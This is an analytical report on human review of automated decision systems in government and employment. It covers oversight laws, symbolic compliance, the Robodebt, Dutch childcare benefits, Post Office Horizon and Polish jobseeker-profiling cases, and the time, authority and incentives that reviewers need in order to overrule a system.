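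The corroboration requirement is weak because the reviewer may use the data that produced the output, as well as personnel files, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. In the Dutch warehouse example, the clocking-in records are accurate and would confirm that the employee was late. A reviewer who learned of the dentist's appointment would have good reason to reject the output as misleading, but the statute does not require the reviewer to ask why the employee was late. It also does not specify any training, authority or minimum time for the reviewer.

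SB 947 is stricter about proof. Once the authorities demonstrate that an employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the rules. This gives employers a strong reason to record what the reviewer looked at, but also a reason to describe the system as one factor among several. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the authorities can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court. Employees cannot bring such cases themselves. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill gave workers a right to sue and a right to a copy of their latest 12 months of data, and that legislators removed both.

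*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a critical blog post, compares the law with a dispute about Amazon. In a 2018 letter, a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. The post objects that this power means little unless we know whether anyone used it, and on what basis. SB 947 improves on this, because an unused power to override would not count as corroboration. But an employer does not have to report how often its reviewers disagree with the system, and if a reviewer corroborated every output for a year, that alone would not break the law.

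### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) set out to test an assumption that these laws share. Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include proposed and enacted laws, official guidance, and US manuals and court cases about risk-assessment tools. Twenty, all proposed or enacted laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials must keep their discretion, or require human input to be meaningful.

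Green found that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that policymakers rarely cite evidence that they can. He also argues that the policies do harm by legitimising faulty systems. An agency can justify adopting a questionable algorithm by saying that an official will check it, and when the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to that official.

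The mammography and hiring experiments support Green's claim about reliability. But an unreliable check can still be worth having if the false override rate is low, and the laws do not require deployers to measure either that rate or the catch rate, which is a serious gap. The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish, because it depends on what agencies would have done without an oversight rule to reassure them. Green's criticism also applies only to real-time oversight of single outputs, not to systemic oversight.

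### Compliance on paper

Symbolic compliance means that an organisation produces the document or signature a law calls for without changing how the work is done. The idea comes from research on American civil rights law. Edelman (1992), in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, argued that when a law is vague about what compliance consists of, employers create visible offices and written policies to show that they are trying to comply, and that these can come to be treated as compliance whether or not they change who gets hired. The terms "meaningful" and "necessary competence" are similarly vague. DLA Piper describes automated decisions in which a policy keeps a person "in the loop" but the workflow gives that person little time, information or authority, so that review becomes "an evidentiary label" to show an inspector.

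New York City's law is the best-measured example, although it requires an audit rather than a human reviewer. The city has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law does not require employers to show that the differences are small or to act on them.

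Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for these documents as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The others may not have been breaking the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, for instance as giving the score more weight than any other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet the definition. An employer can claim that its recruiters weigh the score among other factors and conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders cannot check.

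Those figures date from the law's first months, but a later official audit was no more encouraging. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Complaints are a poor way to detect breaches of the law, since applicants seldom know that software ranked them. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

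### What a legal duty adds

Organisations would do less well with good intentions alone, because a legal duty gives someone inside the organisation a job, a budget and a legal argument to make. The GDPR, for example, obliges public authorities to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to dismiss that officer for doing the work. A reviewer who has no time to read files can already complain to a manager, but once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, the manager will have to consider whether the office is breaking the law.

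Research in Edelman's field offers some evidence for this. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which measures brought more women and Black people into management. Making particular people responsible, through plans, committees and specialist staff, had the broadest effects. Diversity training and evaluations of managers were among the least effective measures. Some programmes worked better in firms under federal affirmative action rules, where a manager was typically responsible for compliance. Diversity in management is a very different problem from errors in benefit decisions, and firms that appoint responsible staff may differ in other ways. Still, the findings suggest that a law requiring deployers to name an official with power over the process will achieve more than one that, like the amended Article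 4, requires them to run a course.

### Decisions that remain with the organisation

A deployer could satisfy the text of all these laws and still have to settle the following for itself:

- How many files a reviewer handles in a day, and whether difficult ones get extra time.
- Whether reviewers see the system's answer before or after they read the evidence, and whether they can find out things that the software did not know.
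- Whether an override takes more work than a confirmation, and what it does to the reviewer's appraisal.
- Who can suspend the whole system, how quickly, and who decides to restart it. The EDPS has published a checklist that covers such powers.
- How to measure the catch rate and the false override rate, and what result would be bad enough to change the process.
- Who collects overrides and successful appeals, looks for patterns and takes them to the vendor, and whether the contract obliges the vendor to respond.
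- Which manager answers for a fault that no single employee caused.
- What say employees and claimants have before the launch, beyond the rights that works-council law gives employees in some countries.
- Whether to use the system at all. Green would have agencies justify this in writing and obtain public approval first, but most deployers can still decide it among themselves.

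## How have organisations lost control with people still in the process?

Public bodies in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain settled such questions for themselves and did great harm. Their staff were still involved in the process. They designed the procedures, read the complaints and took legal advice, and in each case some of them knew, or had heard from a lawyer, that something was wrong years before it stopped.

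### Robodebt and the averaged income

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used to reclaim supposed overpayments of benefits between July 2015 and November 2019. It raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The main account is the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), which Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote after hearing 115 witnesses.

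A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight. Centrelink, the department's benefits service, had the fortnightly earnings that people reported while claiming. The scheme divided the tax office's yearly income figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

A hypothetical cook earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefit. Under simplified rules, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $200. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

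| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

The tax office has her annual income right and she has reported her fortnightly income correctly, so checking the data would not reveal the error. The error comes from averaging her annual income to infer what she earned each fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay hardly varies, but this is rarely true of people who move on and off benefits.

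A mismatch between the two figures can still be a reasonable cue to look at a case. *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), the Australian Public Service Commission's report on the conduct of the officials involved, describes how the department then handled these cases. Before Robodebt, Centrelink would help by using its legal powers to obtain payslips or bank statements. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the documents themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they could not, the department applied the average automatically, even to people who had never received its letter. The department thus removed the step at which a member of staff would have seen that the cook was out of work.

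That step had also limited how many people the department could pursue. Robodebt was a budget measure with a savings target, and the savings depended on volume. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that by the end of 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. The taskforce describes superiors overlooking the poor behaviour of managers known as "deliverers" because those managers got results. Senior officials repeatedly told the taskforce that they had been too busy to pay enough attention to the scheme's legal and ethical risks. The Royal Commission later recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such savings estimates and give the evidence to the finance department, which could then test them.

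### What happened to the warnings in Australia

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that averaging used in this way did not fit the legislation. An early brief told the minister that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 said that no change was necessary. In 2018 an outside law firm advised the department, in a draft, that debts based only on averages were unlawful, and the department never had the draft finalised. An agency that would rather not act can leave advice in draft and say that it has no settled advice. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that agencies either finalise a draft within three months or record why they have decided not to.

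Front-line staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services in early 2017 about debts that people did not owe, but the scheme continued. The Australian Public Service Commission's taskforce found that senior leaders did not always act when junior staff correctly identified risks. In a few cases, managers had probably withheld contentious information from the staff who wrote briefings for ministers because they considered them too junior, although these staff usually had the most relevant expertise.

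Some warnings got lost without anyone suppressing them. One of the officials under investigation received an average of 4,000 emails a month. Junior staff forwarded important messages without saying they were important. When they got no reply, they assumed their superior knew about the problem and accepted it, so each side could believe the other had dealt with it.

Recipients who appealed often won. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme stayed in place. The tribunal was a forum in Bovens's sense, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and nobody had to apply its reasoning to the next 20,000 notices. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-instance rulings that matter for policy and setting up a system to bring them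 to the attention of senior officials.

A Federal Court case ended Robodebt. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, based on averaged income, was invalid. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts that existing checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before. Compensation and repair cost far more than the scheme brought in.

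### The findings against officials

The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that Holmes accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality. She found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. A sealed chapter recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal proceedings.

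The taskforce then examined 16 people under the public service's code of conduct and found that 12 of them, including former heads of agencies, had breached it 97 times. Of these breaches, 42 were of the duty of care and diligence, 38 of the duty to uphold the service's values and reputation, 10 of the duty of honesty and integrity, and 7 of the rule against giving false or misleading information. One official knowingly inserted falsehoods into a document for senior officers. Carelessness was therefore much more common than dishonesty, though the same conduct could breach several rules, so the 97 breaches were not necessarily separate events.

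The consequences were light. The four people who still worked for the public service received sanctions ranging from reprimands to demotion. The law allowed no sanction against anyone who had left, although the Australian Public Service Commission says that in a number of cases the recommendation might well have been dismissal. Former officials have to disclose the breach only if they are asked about it when seeking public service work within five years. The taskforce was struck by how often very senior people blamed their peers, their superiors and their junior staff. Junior staff were at risk of becoming the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, and attention turned back to more senior officials only because an inquiry had access to the emails.

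### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the final amount later. For years its benefits department wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded sums that ruined many of them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An algorithm involved in the affair discriminated, and people often cite the case as the standard example of a discriminatory algorithm, but the algorithm did not determine how much anybody had to repay.

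From 2013 the department used a risk-classification model, trained on earlier applications, to score new ones. Staff examined those with the highest scores, so the model influenced who had to prove their entitlement. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly and had to find out for themselves what the problem might be, if there was one.

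The debts were so large because the department read the law strictly. This reading would have ruined families however the department chose its cases. Suppose a mother has childcare costs of 10,000 euros, receives 8,000 in benefit and has to pay the other 2,000 herself. If she could prove payments of only 9,500, the department concluded that she was entitled to nothing and reclaimed the full 8,000. Under a proportionate rule, it would have reclaimed only the part of the benefit that related to the missing 500. The statute did not clearly require the harsher result, but the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld it until October 2019, when it reversed its own case law.

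In 2013 the Dutch media reported that Bulgarian gangs had been collecting Dutch benefits, and politicians demanded a tougher approach to fraud. The tax administration set up a team to pursue childminding agencies and other intermediaries that it suspected of helping people to cheat. In the case known as CAF 11, officials stopped the benefits of families because they used a particular agency in Eindhoven. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families. They came under suspicion because of their connection with the agency, so even a perfectly fair risk model would not have protected them. Officials also classed many debtors as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of the usual affordable repayment plans.

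Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits department, examined CAF 11 and concluded in a March 2017 memo that the department had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the department continued to contest the parents' claims. The memo became widely known only in 2020, when a parliamentary committee was investigating the affair. It counts heavily against the defence that officials were merely applying a harsh law, because Palmen wrote it more than two years before the Council of State softened its position. In December 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

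After the memo failed, outsiders, including the parents' lawyer, a few members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, kept asking for documents until, in 2019, an official advisory committee found that the department had been institutionally biased in CAF 11. The first parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), criticised the tax administration and ministers, but also parliament for passing an inflexible law and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading of it. A second, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), also found failings in all three branches of the state.

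### Horizon: when an accounting system counts as proof

Horizon was the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters ran most branches under contract. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and if the subpostmaster counted less, the difference appeared as a shortfall. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters cover such shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Horizon itself made no decisions about people, but in practice the Post Office treated its accounting records as decisions that subpostmasters had stolen money.

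Horizon's records could be wrong. In one fault that the High Court later examined, a branch received £8,000 in cash and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. Subpostmasters could not inspect the system to find out why it showed such a shortfall. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence.

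Around 1,000 people were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, and City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that only 50 to 60 were not convicted. Some 236 went to prison, and thousands more lost their contracts or were suspended. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, considers it a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what happened to them.

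In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, Williams concluded that senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the version of Horizon used until 2010 could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", he wrote (quoted in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Employees also knew of defects in the replacement version, and Fujitsu's staff knew of bugs too.

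"Knew or should have known" covers both concealment and negligence, which are very different faults. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report does not separate people by these faults. It deals with the victims' suffering and compensation and does not attribute blame, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the prosecutions, the executives' knowledge, the organisation's culture and the government's role as shareholder as topics. The inquiry intends to publish the remaining volumes together, after the people it criticises have had a chance to respond. According to UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which relays a BBC report, they are expected in early 2027.

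The Post Office had received objections from several sources. Subpostmasters reported unexplained shortfalls, and one of them, Alan Bates, began campaigning in about 2003. In 2013 Second Sight, forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported on defects in Horizon. In the same month a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. Clarke considered the engineer's credibility as a witness fatally undermined. The Post Office did not pass this advice to the people convicted in its prosecutions, and it ended Second Sight's work in 2015.

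By then the prosecutions were ending, but the convictions stood. More than 500 subpostmasters took the Post Office to court in 2017 and won in 2019. They received £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. The courts quashed the first convictions in 2020, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) on the journalist's blog Post Office Scandal. By 30 September 2026 the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

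### Features that recur

The three systems have little in common technically. One divided by 26, one calculated a risk score using a learned model, and one kept accounts. The organisations handled the outputs in much more similar ways.

| | Robodebt | Dutch affair | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the organisation took as established | The averaged income | That a flagged family's claim was suspect | The shortfall |
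| Who had to disprove it | The recipient | The parent | The subpostmaster |
| Legal warning from its own advisers | 2014 and 2018 | 2017 | 2013 |
| Court setback that forced a change | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 |

The practice in the second row probably did the most damage. In the hypothetical benefits office, reviewers are responsible for finding errors. These organisations shifted that responsibility to the people affected, who had the strongest motive to find errors but lacked the records they needed. Someone who could not produce a payslip from five years ago then looked the same as someone who had cheated. A deployer that counted only successful challenges as errors would have concluded that its system was accurate, because most people with a false debt never managed to challenge it.

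The warnings in the third row came from lawyers whose job was to give them. All three organisations had the relevant knowledge in writing, so more expertise would not have helped much. They lacked a rule that someone with the power to stop the process must respond to the advice. The closest the inquiries came to such a rule was the Royal Commission's three-month limit on draft advice, which covers only one way of avoiding a response.

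Complaints also arrived individually, and the organisations handled them that way. When a subpostmaster rang about a shortfall, the Post Office treated it as a problem at one branch. In all three cases, oversight of the system as a whole came largely from campaigners, journalists and lawyers outside the organisations.

### Was it the culture?

Inquiries into such failures often conclude that culture was part of the problem. The Australian Public Service Commission's taskforce concludes, "Ultimately it is about the culture and leadership of the agencies." In *Horizon & Inquiry*, the Post Office itself says the scandal was partly about its culture at the time.

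Several of the Australian officials said that their workplaces were hostile to critical analysis and that colleagues saw criticism as delay. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the officials were facing disciplinary findings and could be expected to blame the culture. The taskforce's other evidence is better because it describes practices that can be checked against documents and does not depend on anyone's excuse. The Department of Social Services had criticised the scheme, at times severely, but the briefings that ministers received at critical points did not adequately reflect this. The Department of Human Services repeatedly refused to share even basic information with the Department of Social Services.

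An unlawful policy explains the false debts in Australia more directly than culture does. Dividing annual income by 26 would have produced them whatever the department's culture, which probably changed little in the middle of 2015, when the procedure changed. But the policy cannot explain why the scheme lasted for more than four years after lawyers had first objected. The case for blaming the law rather than culture is stronger in the Netherlands, because an official who reclaimed a whole year's benefit before October 2019 was following the country's highest administrative court. That still does not excuse the treatment of the CAF 11 families. The argument hardly applies to Horizon, where the fault was in the evidence rather than in the law against theft.

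Political pressure played a part in two of the cases. Robodebt was meant to produce budget savings, and the Dutch fraud team was a response to a political outcry. The taskforce believes that a culture of delivering what the government wanted at all costs made officials reluctant to identify risks. Pressure and culture are hard to separate, because officials' habits determine whether they respond to an impatient minister with candid advice or with a briefing that omits the bad news. The state owned the Post Office but did not manage it from day to day, and no minister had to order the prosecutions. It seems that an organisation can fail in this way without a political target to meet, though the inquiry has yet to report on what the government did as shareholder, and its findings could change that conclusion.

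Individual misconduct is the most direct alternative to culture as an explanation, and it has more support than accounts of "systemic failure" usually allow. Someone falsified that document, and someone decided not to send Clarke's advice to the people whom the Post Office had convicted. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that British police are concentrating on 15 suspects from a pool of more than 50 people, and had interviewed 12 of them under caution by late November 2026. They have not yet sent prosecutors the files for a decision on charges. The Australian Public Service Commission blames both "a relatively small number of public servants" and the workplace cultures around them.

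These do not contradict each other. A few people can start a bad scheme or conceal its faults, but in Australia it also took many more people leaving emails unanswered or accepting assurances without checking them. Post Office chair Nigel Railton makes a similar point about Horizon, that many people made harmful choices over two decades (Post Office, 2025). Culture therefore better explains how long the harm continued than how it began. The harm began with specific decisions that somebody could have refused to take, such as using an average without a payslip or treating a shortfall as theft. Responding to these cases only with a programme on values would leave such decisions unchanged. The taskforce notes that Australian officials already had yearly training on their code of conduct.

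These cases don't show how common such failures are. They are famous because they went wrong, and inquiries seldom investigate systems that work. Many agencies may have sound software even though their staff are afraid to criticise, in which case a hostile culture would be a poor predictor of failure. Many others may have issued false debts that were too small or too scattered for anyone to sue over. To find out, researchers would have to recheck a random sample of decisions from every system that a government introduced in a particular year.

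## What does a reviewer need in order to overrule the system?

Noticing a wrong output is useful only if the reviewer can overrule it. Most deployers say their reviewers can. For five years, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people. Advisers could overrule it throughout that time but hardly ever did.

### Poland's jobseeker profiling

From 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted people who registered as unemployed into three categories, using 24 pieces of data. Advisers recorded eight of these at registration, including age, gender and disability. They gathered the rest in an interview whose questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For instance, when an adviser asked about the main obstacle to returning to work, the reply had to fit one of 22 options.

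AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by Jedrzej Niklas, explains the categories. The first, with 2% to 5% of people, was for those who would soon find work and needed little help. The second, with about two thirds, received most of the resources. The third, with around 30%, was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. Moving someone from the third category to the second could determine whether they got any help.

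The category the algorithm calculated was meant only as advice, which the adviser could accept or refuse. Early statistics indicate that advisers refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. At that rate there would be 100 overrides a month in the hypothetical benefits office, and at least 300 of its 400 wrong decisions would go uncorrected even if every override were correct.

Few people who dealt with the algorithm seem to have thought it was usually right, so accuracy probably doesn't explain the low rate of overrides. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

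According to AlgorithmWatch, advisers mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The EDPS adds that advisers had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Those managers were probably not following orders from the ministry. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that Poland had decentralised its job centres in 2000, so the ministry could influence them only indirectly, through legislation and software.

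In many job centres the computer's answer was effectively the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. Some advisers adjusted the category to suit what the jobseeker wanted. All of them worked under the same law with the same software, so the differences seem to come from how each centre was run. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research on oversight concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected such working conditions.

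The job centres were also short of staff and money. In 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in any employment programme. These shortages made automatic sorting attractive to the government, and they also left advisers without time to check the results. The government abolished the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. The ruling did not depend on whether advisers could overrule the system.

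### Authority to override, and to stop everything

The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions. The EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance. One part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and the other applies where staff have the authority to disregard an output or suspend the system.

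On authority, the checklist includes a written description of each reviewer's supervisory tasks that explicitly mentions overriding. A Polish adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides could have used such a document to object, though it would have been less useful to an adviser who feared awkward questions later. The checklist also includes a formal way to settle disagreements between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence, with escalation to senior management where necessary. Escalating only overrides could backfire by giving reviewers a reason to confirm the system's decisions.

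A reviewer who suspects that the system has counted childcare refunds as income in hundreds of claims also needs the authority to stop the system. Under the checklist, a formal mechanism should protect this "stop-the-line" authority. Suspicion should be enough to use it, because a front-line employee can rarely prove such a fault from the files she handles.

The benefits office issues about 500 decisions a working day. Halting for a day over a false alarm would make about 500 people wait an extra day, and some of them may have rent to pay. If the fault were real and affected one decision in twenty, each day without a halt would produce about 25 more wrong decisions, some of which the office might never find.

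A halt need not cover every decision. Herrmann (2026) distinguishes several ways to intervene in automated case decisions in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. A user can reject or modify one decision, change the data or the rule behind it for that case only, or temporarily change how the system treats a certain type of future case. For example, the benefits office could hold every refusal that involves a childcare refund and let the rest go out.

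The checklist does not specify who may restart the system. That should probably be someone whose targets do not suffer while it is off. The EDPS also gives no example of an agency whose staff have used their authority to stop a system, so it is hard to say how many stops would be false alarms.

### How much time a file gets

Suppose that each of the office's ten reviewers has 140 hours a month for reading files. Together they have 1,400 hours, or 8.4 minutes for each of the 10,000 decisions. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the payslips and work out the income, they can review 4,200 cases. The other 5,800 get no proper review, even if the office's procedures require one.

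The office would need 24 reviewers to read every file properly. It could instead automate less and give the complicated claims to caseworkers, who would also need time. If it can do neither, it has to choose which 4,200 files to read.

If the office chose the 4,200 files at random, they would contain only about 168 of the 400 wrong decisions. Even perfect reviewers would then correct fewer than the 200 that hurried reviewers find by skimming every file with a catch rate of 50%. The office therefore needs some idea of where the errors are. Suppose 3,000 of the decisions are refusals, and these contain 300 of the errors. The reviewers could read every refusal and a random 1,200 of the 7,000 approvals. The table is based on the assumption that the extra time raises their catch rate to 70% and leaves their false override rate at 2%.

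| | All 10,000 files, 8.4 minutes each | 4,200 selected files, 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among the files read | 400 | 317 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 200 | 222 |
| Correct decisions among the files read | 9,600 | 3,883 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 192 | 78 |

The gain in corrected errors is small and would disappear if the catch rate rose only to 60%. The larger benefit is that reviewers overturn 114 fewer correct decisions, simply because they review fewer of them.

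The drawback is that nobody reviews 5,800 approvals, about 83 of which are wrong, for instance because the payment is too low. The EDPS accepts sampling where full review is impractical, but warns that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends closer scrutiny of high-risk decisions and of those where the system's confidence is lowest. The office would also have to stop telling claimants that an official checks every decision. If no person takes part in those 5,800 decisions, they are solely automated, and the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR apply.

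The checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for staff who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It does not suggest a figure for the maximum workload, so an office could nominally comply by setting a limit of 50 files a day. A deployer would do better to time some careful reviews and base the limit on those times.

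### Grounds for disagreeing

Even with enough time and authority, reviewers may overrule the wrong outputs. In a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested how professionals in hiring and lending use advice that they are free to ignore (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, final report, 2025).

The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring part, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending part, they decided how much of a loan to repay after it had tripled in value, and could keep all of it. The researchers then trained systems to predict who would do well. The discriminatory version used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving both out of the fair version reduced accuracy in the lending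 task from 91.7% to 84.5%.

In the main experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair system's recommendations and a third saw the discriminatory system's. The researchers told those with a system which kind they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if they chose applicants who had added up more sums or repaid more of the loan.

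Without a system, participants favoured women over men. This difference disappeared with the fair system and reversed with the discriminatory one, where Italian applicants were also at a disadvantage. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one.

They did not follow either very closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that participants chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the system graded that applicant two points higher. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system. The discriminatory advice still changed the overall result, because small effects in one direction add up over more than 5,000 choices. Participants in the American hiring experiment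 followed biased recommendations much more closely. One possible reason for the difference is that Gaudeul and colleagues first asked their participants which kinds of applicant they preferred and showed them a summary of their answers.

These preferences also affected the choices. German participants tended to prefer Germans and Italians preferred Italians, and the fair system did not remove this bias. The researchers had worried that accurate advice might even make prejudice more effective. Suppose a woman would score 7 and a man 6, and a manager picks the man unless the woman seems at least two points better. The manager would pick the man if given accurate predictions, but without them might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and pick the woman. The experiment showed no sign of this effect, and participants' preferences had about the same influence with a system as without one.

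The professionals therefore had the power to overrule and used it, but not selectively. This may be partly because they had no information that the discriminatory system lacked. The researchers had deliberately limited the system to the facts that participants saw, and even the "interview" was only a score calculated from a questionnaire. In later interviews, participants said that they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities. The experiment could not test this claim because it gave them no such information.

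The deployer can give a benefits reviewer that information, for example by letting her read the claimant's letters and phone the claimant. Without it, she can disagree with the system only on a hunch, which may partly reflect her prejudices. In Poland, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry recommended that advisers hide the questionnaire and its answer options from jobseekers to prevent abuse. A jobseeker who could not see the 22 options could not point out that the adviser had picked the wrong one.

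Reviewers also need to know the subject. The EDPS observes that staff who feel unqualified tend to defer to the system's apparent expertise. Experience partly protected the radiologists in the mammography experiment against wrong suggestions. Under the checklist, deployers should set out the competences each role requires and periodically test how well staff decide without the system.

The professionals in the Commission's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override, which the Polish advisers had also lacked. A benefits office could tell its reviewers to override when a document contradicts a figure the system used, or when a fact missing from the system changes the claimant's entitlement. It could add that sympathy or dislike for a claimant is not a reason to override. Such guidance would also make it easier to check overrides for bias, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend.

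### Job security and performance targets

In the follow-up interviews, participants also saw their role as representing the employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. The EDPS takes this as a sign that an organisation's culture or strategy can undermine oversight. The evidence is thin, because only 13 volunteers took part in the interviews and workshops, and nobody in the experiment itself had an employer to please. But people have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to put a company's interests ahead of fairness.

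A public agency needs staff who follow its rules, so this kind of loyalty is not always a fault. But loyal reviewers are likely to correct errors only as far as they believe their employer wants them to.

Reviewers will judge whether they can safely overrule the system partly by what happens to colleagues who disagree with it. The EDPS considers stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours the basis of effective oversight. It gives the example of subcontractors' staff who check flagged social media posts, often within seconds and without psychological support. It doesn't compare permanent and temporary staff, so we can only guess how job security affects overrides. It is reasonable to guess that insecure work discourages them, because a reviewer on a three-month contract could lose her renewal over a mistaken override and gains little from a correct one.

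Performance targets can penalise reviewers for overruling the system, even if no manager intends it. Robodebt's targets openly favoured volume, but an ordinary daily quota can have a similar effect. Suppose that confirming a decision takes 8 minutes and overriding one takes 40, because the reviewer has to contact the claimant and write down her reasons. In a seven-hour day, a reviewer who overrides two wrong decisions completes 44 files. A colleague who misses both errors completes 52. If the target is 50, only the colleague who missed the errors meets it.

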